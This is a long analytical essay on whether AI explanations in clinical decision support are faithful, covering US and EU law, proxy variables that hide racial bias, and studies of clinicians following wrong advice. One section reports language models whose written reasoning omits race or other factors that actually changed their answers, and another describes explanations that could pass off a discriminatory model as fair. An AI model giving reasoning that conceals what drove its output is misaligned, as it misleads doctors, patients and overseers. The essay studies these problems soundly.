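She most needed a warning about citalopram's risk to her heart, which her doctor owes her whether or not any software is involved. The argument from respect seems to support telling her that the doctor used AI, how accurate it is for patients like her, and why the doctor agreed with it. It gives much less support to showing her a list of weights.

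### When no test can confirm the answer

In a well-equipped hospital, a doctor who doubts an AI model's output can order another test or call a specialist, but in much of the world doctors can't do either. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lack of tests and specialists makes explanations critical in low- and middle-income countries, where doctors often have to rely on their own experience and their colleagues' advice. Rural clinics in rich countries can have similar shortages.

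In a clinic with no CT scanner, software might warn that a breathless man probably has a blood clot in his lungs. If the doctor sees only the warning, she can do little but accept it or ignore it. If the software also lists recent surgery, a fast pulse and a swollen leg, she can examine the leg. She may remember that it has been swollen since a motorcycle accident years ago. She still can't check the output, but she has checked one of the inputs, and for that she needed only an accurate list of the inputs, not their weights.

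But the shortage of tests also makes a false explanation harder to catch. If the warning was actually based on the surgery and the pulse, and not the leg, her discovery about the leg could lead her to dismiss a correct warning. In a city hospital, a scan would probably reveal her mistake.

Susanto and colleagues cite research in which clinicians were more willing to accept AI results they could understand, including studies of software for this kind of clot. Acceptance is a poor measure of benefit, because a misleading explanation can also increase acceptance. Susanto and colleagues also describe a prototype for assessing heart disease risk in Indonesia, which improved doctors' risk assessments and statin prescriptions and saved them time. These gains came from the tool as a whole, and they do not separate out the explanation's contribution.

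Direct evidence from poorer countries is scarce. Susanto and colleagues cite a review in which 91% of studies evaluating AI in clinical settings took place in secondary or tertiary care, and all of them in high-income countries. They also call time arguably the scarcest resource in the clinics they have in mind, so an explanation that takes a minute to read has a real drawback there.

### What American law requires

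In the United States, giving doctors a reviewable basis for a recommendation can help to exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or with other medical information such as guidelines.
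- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its current non-binding guidance, dated 29 January 2026 (FDA, 2026). Software that reads X-rays remains a device however good its explanations are. The citalopram software, which reads only records, might qualify for the exemption, but it would have a better chance if it offered a ranked list of antidepressants, because the FDA regards software that outputs a specific treatment as failing the third condition. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

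For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends telling the doctor in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, and how its makers developed and validated it. This includes describing the patients in the data and any groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely. The output should also give relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data. The FDA adds that doctors can more easily understand a recommendation if they see how the software applied its logic to the patient. It excludes software for urgent decisions because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also warns that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure.

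On a natural reading, this requires a faithful explanation, because a doctor who gets an invented reason has not reviewed the basis for the recommendation. But the FDA sets no test of faithfulness. It says some developers may need usability testing, which can show whether doctors understand an explanation but not whether the explanation is true. If the software is exempt, the FDA also does not review it before doctors use it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could therefore help a product avoid the review that might have shown the explanation to be unfaithful. Babic and colleagues wanted roughly the opposite policy, with more trials and no demand for explanations, although they would presumably welcome the validation results that the FDA wants doctors to see.

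Separate federal rules cover electronic health records. In late 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record systems, finalised the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in them. Developers had to disclose 31 "source attributes" describing how each tool was built, validated and maintained, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). These include who funded the tool, whether it uses particular demographic data, what it is and isn't meant for, and the data used to train and test it, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). In a letter opposing repeal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

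The label does not explain any individual output, so faithfulness hardly applies to it. But it could provide answers to several questions on Ploug and Holm's list that a feature attribution cannot, such as who paid for the tool.

On 28 October 2026 ONC published a final rule, known as HTI-5, that removes these requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Part of ONC's reasoning was that developers had reported little engagement from clinicians. That may well be true, but a hospital committee choosing between products could use information that a doctor on the ward never opens. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification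 Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has left open whether it will return to AI oversight in a later rule.

The repeal could also make it harder for hospitals to comply with a federal rule against discrimination. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, forbids covered organisations to discriminate through such tools on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure any of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Until now the label has been an obvious place to look for those inputs. HHS has said that the rule does not prescribe particular steps for identifying the risk.

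A hospital can comply without explaining anything to anyone, for example by comparing a tool's error rates across racial groups. The required search might also miss a tool that relies on a proxy for race, even though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

Lexaris' *45 CFR Part 92*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026, still includes the rule on decision support tools, but that rule may now cover less. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new HHS rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal effects whether or not anyone intended them, to establish discrimination under Title VI. The Affordable Care Act's ban on racial discrimination is based on Title VI, so the change could make it harder to challenge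 a model that disadvantages Black patients by accident. How far the change affects the rule on decision support tools is unsettled.

### What European law requires

The clearest legal demand for a faithful explanation comes from a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means (case C-203/22).

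The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency might meet the requirement by telling her how much changes in her personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the rerun test that Babic and colleagues propose for doctors. If the information was claimed to be a trade secret, the agency would have to give it to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

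The word "actually" matters most here. A plausible account of how such scores usually work would not satisfy the ruling, nor would the output of a simpler model that happened to agree with the original. But the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly serious effects. A doctor who considers the citalopram recommendation and makes up her own mind has not made such a decision. The boundary is not completely clear, because the same court held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, the right might apply to a clinic whose doctors approved nearly every recommendation without reading it.

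The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more directly relevant to medicine. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them transparently enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Ploug and Holm note that high-risk systems would include most or all AI in health care, and they read the article as going further than the GDPR. But the article doesn't require a reason for each output. The instructions for use must describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A maker could plausibly comply by providing good instructions, accuracy figures and warnings about known weaknesses.

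Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance and override it. An explanation that led a doctor to misread the output would work against this duty. But the article does not require that she get an explanation, so a hospital that withheld unreliable ones could argue that it was taking Article 14 seriously.

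Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it will be of limited use to most patients. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be based on the output of a system on the Act's own list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency patient triage, eligibility for public healthcare services, and the pricing of health insurance. It does not include diagnostic or treatment software in general, which instead counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. A patient given low priority by a triage system could therefore invoke Article 86, but the woman prescribed citalopram probably could not.

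A patient who qualifies can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A truthful answer might be that the software scored her as low priority and the nurse accepted the score, which would not tell her why the score was low. The article does not specify how faithful an account of the model has to be, although it is hard to see how an invented one could count as meaningful.

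Under the AI Act's original timetable, the duties for the listed uses and Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Under either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply in late 2026 to software that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

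### The facts in dispute

Supporters and critics disagree in large part about what happens when people read explanations, which researchers can test. One question is whether explanations reveal bias. Amann and colleagues think they can, if the important features point to a problem and readers are alert to that possibility. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still omit the input that would reveal its bias. Explanations may therefore fail to expose bias, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens.

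Another question is whether explanations increase over-reliance. Amann and colleagues expect a doctor who can see the reasons to catch more of the software's mistakes. Babic and colleagues expect her to fit the reasons to what she already believes. Both seem psychologically realistic and could happen in the same clinic, so what matters is how many patients each affects and how badly.

The answer may also depend on who reads the explanation. Amann and colleagues note that developers can work with more complex explanations than doctors or patients can. A cardiologist would probably notice at once that the heart attack was missing from the list, while a junior doctor might not, and the patient might not know that it mattered.

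## How an explanation can leave out a model's racial bias

A cardiologist expects to see the heart attack in the software's list of reasons, so she may notice if it is missing. But few readers want to see a patient's race among the reasons for a treatment, so a list without it looks right even if race decided the output. Race can be left out even when nobody meant to hide anything.

### Proxies

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 500 Black and 500 white, and uses software to decide who gets extra care from a nurse. The software denies it to all 500 Black patients and grants it to everyone else. Most of the Black patients live on the east side of town and most of the white patients on the west side, so neighbourhood matches race for 950 of the 1,000:

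| | Patients | The software | The rule "deny if from the east side" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, east side | 475 | Deny | Deny |
| Black, west side | 25 | Deny | Grant |
| White, east side | 25 | Grant | Deny |
| White, west side | 475 | Grant | Grant |

The rule agrees with the software on 950 patients, so as an explanation it has 95% fidelity, and it never mentions race. A reader might dislike the rule but could think of innocent reasons for it, such as a shortage of nurses on the east side. The 50 patients the rule gets wrong reveal the software's racial bias, because the software refuses every Black patient from the west side and accepts every white patient from the east side. These patients lower the fidelity score by only five percentage points.

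Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if O(E) ≠ O\*(B). O(E) is 1 if a user who sees the explanation E trusts the model B, and 0 if not. O\*(B) is 1 if the model deserves trust, and 0 if not. The model in the example does not deserve trust, so the rule misleads anyone who reads it and then trusts the model.

They base their proofs on a simplified reader, who trusts a model if its explanation includes the inputs she wants to see, leaves out the ones she considers improper, and agrees with the model often enough. Their first theorem, that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead, follows easily. If a proper input always matches an improper one, as age matched the insurer in the citalopram example, the explanation can cite the proper one instead.

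Real proxies are imperfect, and the second theorem covers them. A misleading explanation exists whenever

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here L(E, B) is how often the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the model. ε_R is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that avoids the improper inputs. ε_A is the fidelity lost by explaining that substitute only in terms the reader finds acceptable, and ε₊ is the most disagreement she will tolerate. In the hospital example, "deny if Black" always agrees with the software, so the first term is 0. The best substitute is the neighbourhood rule, so ε_R is 5%. That rule is already readable, so ε_A is 0. The sum is 10%. The theorem therefore guarantees a misleading explanation for any reader who would accept 90% fidelity and considers neighbourhood a reasonable input. The guarantee is conservative, because the rule actually reaches 95%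 fidelity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested real readers, using a model for bail decisions. They call their 47 participants domain experts, but all were law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the rest some familiarity. The students went through 37 facts that American courts had recorded about defendants and marked which ones a model should and shouldn't use. They most wanted it to exclude race and gender and to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

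Next, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, assigned at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. All three explanations had a fidelity of 97% to 99%.

| What the student saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules, which use race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
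| An explanation with none of the four | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates but not race or gender | 88% |

Students who saw the last explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw its rules, although the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations described correlations, not causes. The ratio is imprecise because only about ten students saw each version. The 9.1% who trusted the model after seeing its rules were one student in eleven, and if one more had trusted it, the ratio would have fallen to about five. But the difference between a tenth and nearly nine-tenths is too large to put down to chance. The researchers designed the explanation to win trust, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary explanations mislead people this badly.

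A developer could use an explanation that leaves out race to pass off a discriminatory model as fair. Ordinary methods can also produce such explanations by accident, because they are designed for high fidelity, and replacing race with a closely correlated feature reduces fidelity very little.

### The wrong target

The neighbourhood rule misstates what the software did, but an explanation can also be perfectly faithful and still give no hint of bias, if the model is good at predicting the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented the best-known case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a study of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

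Patients with a risk score in the top 3% qualified automatically, and those above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctor for consideration. The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. At the threshold for qualifying automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score (4.8 against 3.8). The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

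Race was not one of the algorithm's inputs. It used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and the health systems used predicted cost as a measure of need. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm correctly predicted lower costs for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, and so gave them lower scores.

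Obermeyer and colleagues didn't test explanations, but a faithful explanation of the model they studied could leave out its racial bias. In a hypothetical case, two women have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. One saw three specialists last year and had an operation. The other, who is Black, couldn't get time off work to see a specialist and went to the emergency department once. A feature attribution would show that the specialist visits and the operation raised the first woman's score, and that the lack of them lowered the second woman's. Both explanations would be accurate, and they would make medical sense because people who see many specialists are usually quite ill. An interpretable model wouldn't reveal the bias either, since a score sheet fitted to costs would give points for the same things.

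The doctor would learn more from the sentence, "This score predicts next year's medical costs." A label could include it because it describes how the developers built the product and is the same for every patient. Even then, she might not have objected. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs, so the whole industry seems to have thought cost was a reasonable target.

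The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, without using race, to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% with the highest scores when the model predicted total cost, but 26.7% when it predicted chronic illnesses that would flare up. The doctors who made the final decisions about most patients did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be chance. The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

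### Race in the notes

Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent bias in the cost algorithm, and race is hard to remove from written notes. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied nurses' notes on nearly 58,000 patients from hospitals in Boston and New York. They deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian", then trained models to guess the race each patient had reported. Given one Black and one white patient, the best model could tell which was which 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York.

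Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease. Others reflected what nurses tend to write down. "Reddened" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, though nurses should record these signs in everyone. Notes on Black patients more often contained "very difficult" or "very demanding". In one case, adding that a patient's mother was "loving and caring" changed a model's prediction from Black to white. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the Boston figure fell only to 73%.

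A model that can guess patients' race does not necessarily treat them differently. To test whether it might, the researchers ran a simulation with 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients. They randomly assigned half of the patients an imaginary condition that called for a treatment such as a painkiller, then invented treatment decisions that favoured white patients. They trained a simple model to predict those decisions from the redacted notes and the condition. When eligible white patients had received the treatment ten percentage points more often than eligible Black patients, the model recommended it to white patients about three points more often. When the original difference was 30 points, the model's was nearly ten. The model therefore reproduced about a third of the bias, even though the notes never mentioned race. That share might be larger or smaller with real treatment decisions.

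If such a model refused a Black patient a painkiller, a faithful explanation would attribute the refusal to many ordinary words in her notes. Adam and colleagues argue that even a perfect highlighting tool would not help, because experts couldn't tell which of the highlighted words conveyed race. In support, they asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses.

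That evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it misclassified and two that it classified with low confidence, so the model would have scored only about 50% on the same ten. The physicians also saw single notes, while the best model used everything the nurses had written during a patient's stay. The conclusion is still plausible, because few doctors would suspect that the word "husband" was a clue to race, as it was in Boston.

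### Explanations that are worse for some patients

Fidelity is an average, so it can be high overall even when it is low for a minority group. Suppose an explanation agrees with the software for 864 of 900 white patients (96%) and 76 of 100 Black patients (76%). Its overall fidelity is 94%, and a doctor who knows only that figure will rely too much on the explanation when treating Black patients. If the software applies a different rule to Black patients, an explanation fitted mostly to white patients may leave that rule out.

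Using data from health care, finance, college admissions and criminal justice, Balagopalan and colleagues found in *The Road to Explainability Is Paved with Bias* (2022) that the fidelity of common explanation methods differed between groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, cites work by Begley and colleagues that found explanations to be systematically worse for demographic minorities. Developers could at least make the problem visible by reporting fidelity for each group.

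An explanation may also fail to reveal a cue that nobody has thought to test for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on a planted cue. They found that explanations were poor at revealing the cue to someone who didn't already know what it was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur. Race may be such a cue in medical images. Adam and colleagues cite a study in which models could identify patients' race from chest X-rays but expert radiologists could not. A radiologist who doesn't know what the model is detecting is unlikely to recognise it in a heat map.

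### Written reasoning that never mentions race

A language model's written reasoning can include a statement such as "I considered the patient's race", but early evidence suggested that this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions that invite stereotyped answers. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models frequently justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the feature that had influenced it.

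Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran the most direct medical test in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They used two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to label. One feature responded strongly to mentions of Black patients. The researchers gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, then asked again after making this feature more active.

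The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up the equivalent feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race first, and after the first change they usually stated that the patient was Black. But none of the reasoning that followed contained a word for race. In one example, the model cited the patient's stress and a medicine for a mental health condition.

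*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found that clinical research lacks comparisons of a model's internal computation with its written reasoning, and this experiment comes close to one. Its weakness is that the feature also responded to cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison, so turning it up may have introduced the idea of violence along with the patient's race. In either case, the written reasoning left out what had changed the answer.

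Other tests of medical AI have found similar omissions, though not of race. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared how much each fact in a medical exam question affected a model's answer with how often the model's explanations mentioned it. In one question, the patient's mental state affected Claude's answer more than anything else, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned the vital signs, which affected the answer much less.

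In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinical details in exam questions, including the patient's age and sex. In 72.9% of these edits, neither the written reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. For example, when they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", one model still reasoned about the acute form. Two clinicians checked a sample and found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits, so the unchanged answers are unsurprising. But if a model's reasoning often fails to reflect a change in the patient's sex, it is unlikely to be a reliable record of how race affected the answer.

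Two studies outside clinical care did look at race or ethnicity. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) asked models to choose a physician for a user. Ethnicity accounted for 3.5% of the measured influence on their choices but appeared in at most 0.03% of the 21,143 reasons they gave. The effects were small, and the models recommended Black women 3.9 percentage points more often than white men. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for unstated influences. A language model suggests factors that might affect a decision. The researchers' program then varies each factor in the input and keeps those that change the decisions without appearing in the reasoning. Across seven models, the search found that race and gender affected hiring decisions. It also found influences that earlier manual work had missed, such as fluency in Spanish.

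Studies disagree on whether race still changes models' medical answers. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and found differences by race, income and housing that had no medical justification. But Young and Matthews found almost no differences by race or sex in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). They gave 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, pain cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or suggested by a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings were equal to within one point out of ten. The results for opioid decisions were less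 certain, and the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Young and Matthews also point out that models often change their answers when the prompt stays the same. In one set of measurements they cite, this happened in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs, depending on the model. Answers that change with the patient's race are therefore evidence of bias only if they change more often than answers to a repeated, identical prompt. Some earlier audits didn't make this comparison and may have overstated the bias.

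When a model's reasoning doesn't mention race, a doctor can't tell from it whether the model is biased. An unbiased model has no reason to mention race, and the biased models in these tests hardly ever did. Bias can also appear only in the explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats stereotypes in an explanation and changes in the answer as separate things to measure, because a model may keep its answer and change only the explanation when a patient's race is added.

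### What testing can find

Newer tests can catch some misleading explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called AXE, which scores an explanation by how well its top-ranked inputs predict the model's output. For each patient, AXE finds the other patients who are most similar on those inputs alone and checks whether the model gave most of them the same output. In the hospital example, the true explanation, which names race, would score 100%, while one that names neighbourhood would score about 95%.

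The researchers tested AXE ten times on credit and criminal justice data, using models that relied only on race or gender but misled standard explanation tools into naming something else. AXE scored the correct explanation highest every time. Two older measures, which alter inputs and record how far the output moves, failed half the time between them. But the false reasons in these tests were fairly poor proxies that predicted the model's output only 68% to 77% of the time. The scores would be much closer with a 95% proxy, and AXE could not distinguish a perfect proxy from race. AXE would also give a good score to a faithful explanation of Obermeyer's cost algorithm, because it tests whether an explanation is accurate about the model, not whether the model's target is sensible.

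Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post-hoc explanation can certify that a model reasons fairly, because past patients' records alone aren't enough to separate the influence of race from that of everything correlated with it. Doing so also requires assumptions about what causes what.

Comparing outcomes by group avoids much of this difficulty, because nobody has to know how the model works. In the hospital example, counting the refusals shows that the software refused all 500 Black patients and none of the 500 white patients. If the software actually used the east-side rule, it would refuse 95% of Black patients and 5% of white patients, and the count would show that too. The count would reveal the disparity whether race entered through an address or through a nurse's choice of words. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with the six law students who had not taken part in their main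 test. These students could ask how the bail model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one trusted it.

The hospital has to compare the right outcome. The cost algorithm looked unbiased when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the costs of Black and white patients with the same score, but looked biased when they compared how ill those patients were. Developers can check for this problem before building a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a check that used the records of only 1,024 patients to find which of several possible prediction targets, including total cost and chronic illness, would produce the least bias.

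The audits of language models change the patient's race and rerun the model. The cost algorithm never received race as an input, so this test would have left every score the same and would not have revealed the bias.

Group comparisons only work if the hospital has recorded race and has enough patients in each group. A difference between groups isn't always bias, because one group may be more ill than another. Comparisons can also miss unfair reasoning that happens to produce equal results. Popoola and Sheppard imagine a lender whose model approves two applicants with identical finances, but counts debt more heavily against one because of the group she belongs to. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this bias, but a faithful explanation of each decision might.

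An individual doctor can't make these comparisons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see a model's alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge its accuracy across a population. Hundreds of American hospitals used one sepsis warning system before anyone had evaluated it independently, and it missed two-thirds of cases. In the hospital with the biased software, a doctor whose Black patient lives on the east side would see only one refusal and a plausible reason for it.

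## Whether explanations make clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers have given hundreds of clinicians a recommendation with a plausible reason for it, then observed whether they followed it. Most of this work used vignette studies, which present written or simulated cases instead of real patients. In many of these studies, the researchers deliberately made some of the advice wrong.

Readers can easily mistake the effect of wrong advice for the effect of the explanation that comes with it. Suppose that 40 of 100 doctors choose a suitable drug unaided, 33 do so after the software wrongly recommends citalopram, and 30 do so when it also lists four reasons. The drop from 40 to 30 shows that the software did harm, but only the difference between 33 and 30 shows whether withholding the explanation would help. Few experiments measure that difference well.

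Wrong advice can be very persuasive even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with unexplained suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

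### The antidepressant experiment

Jacobs and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the citalopram case. Their 220 participants were American clinicians who had prescribed antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each answered 17 questions about invented patients with depression. Five questions came with no advice. In the other twelve, a supposed machine-learning system recommended a drug, and its top recommendation was right eight times and wrong four. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

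Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). A clinician's score on a question was the rating of the drug she picked.

The recommendations appeared with one of four kinds of explanation:

- None.
- A placebo, which said only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes. This sounds like a reason but contains no information about the patient.
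- A feature list, which named four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation.
- Rules of thumb for prescribing, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. These included reasons to avoid a drug as well as reasons to choose it.

The placebo was there to separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content. With no advice at all, the clinicians' mean score was 0.357. With advice, the means were as follows:

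| Explanation shown | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Taken together, the wrong recommendations lowered the mean score to 0.299, significantly below the score with no advice. When Jacobs and colleagues looked at each kind of explanation separately, the score was significantly lower than with no advice only when the wrong advice came with a feature list.

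That result is the fall in score from 0.357 to 0.262, a difference of 0.095. Wrong advice without an explanation lowered the score to 0.298, which accounts for 0.059 of the fall. The feature list can account for at most the remaining 0.036, and the researchers report no significant difference between wrong advice with the list and without it. The margins of error (0.250 to 0.345 without the list, 0.214 to 0.310 with it) overlap for more than half their length. Jacobs and colleagues write that explanations can make over-reliance worse, which their data suggest but do not show.

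The feature list didn't noticeably help when the advice was right either; the score was 0.397 with the list and 0.394 without it. Right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones two to one, so the overall averages were 0.362 for unexplained advice and 0.352 for advice with a feature list. On these figures, withholding the list would have made very little difference to the average patient, though it might have mattered to the patient with heart disease.

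When the advice was wrong, the rules of thumb did best, at 0.327. This would fit Fok's theory that explanations help when they let people check the answer, because a doctor can check a rule to avoid a drug in heart disease against the patient's record. But the differences between explanations are again small enough to be due to chance. Jacobs and colleagues suspect the feature list did worst because it was short and easy to take in.

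The clinicians lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. When the recommendation was right, they averaged 0.384, but they would have scored 1 if they had always followed it. The software on its own would have scored 0.667 overall, nearly twice what the clinicians scored with its help. Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning picked the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. That 5% is so low that many in the group must hardly have considered the advice. One reason may be that the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so nobody could learn from experience how far to trust any of them.

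Jacobs and colleagues made up the recommendations and explanations without using a model, so the four listed factors did not describe any computation. The experiment tests how plausible reasons affect a reader. It can't show whether a faithful list, one that left out the heart disease because a model had ignored it, would have made clinicians wary.

### Doses with no right answer

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) used a real system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but experts disagree about the best doses.

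The researchers asked 86 intensive care doctors to set fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 simulated patients each. The doctors saw either no suggestion, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the features that had mattered most. The AI's suggestion moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose unaided for the same patients, and by 85 when the explanation was added. The vasopressor dose moved by an average of 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation.

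This experiment compared the same advice with and without reasons, and the reasons made no measurable difference. But because there was no correct dose to compare against, nobody can say whether a doctor who moved towards the AI was making a mistake. The average shift could also hide opposite effects if the list of features persuaded some doctors and put others off, and several participants did complain that the listed features made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

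After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average. Their ratings were unrelated to how closely they had followed the explained advice, so a hospital that asks its staff whether the explanations are helpful will learn little about whether the explanations are changing prescriptions. In the antidepressant experiment, too, clinicians were about equally confident in their choices whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

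### Marks on scans

A 2026 study is the most direct test of wrong advice with and without an explanation, and it suggests the opposite. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The radiologists read them first unaided, then with an AI rating, and then with the rating and a heat map. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but still believable.

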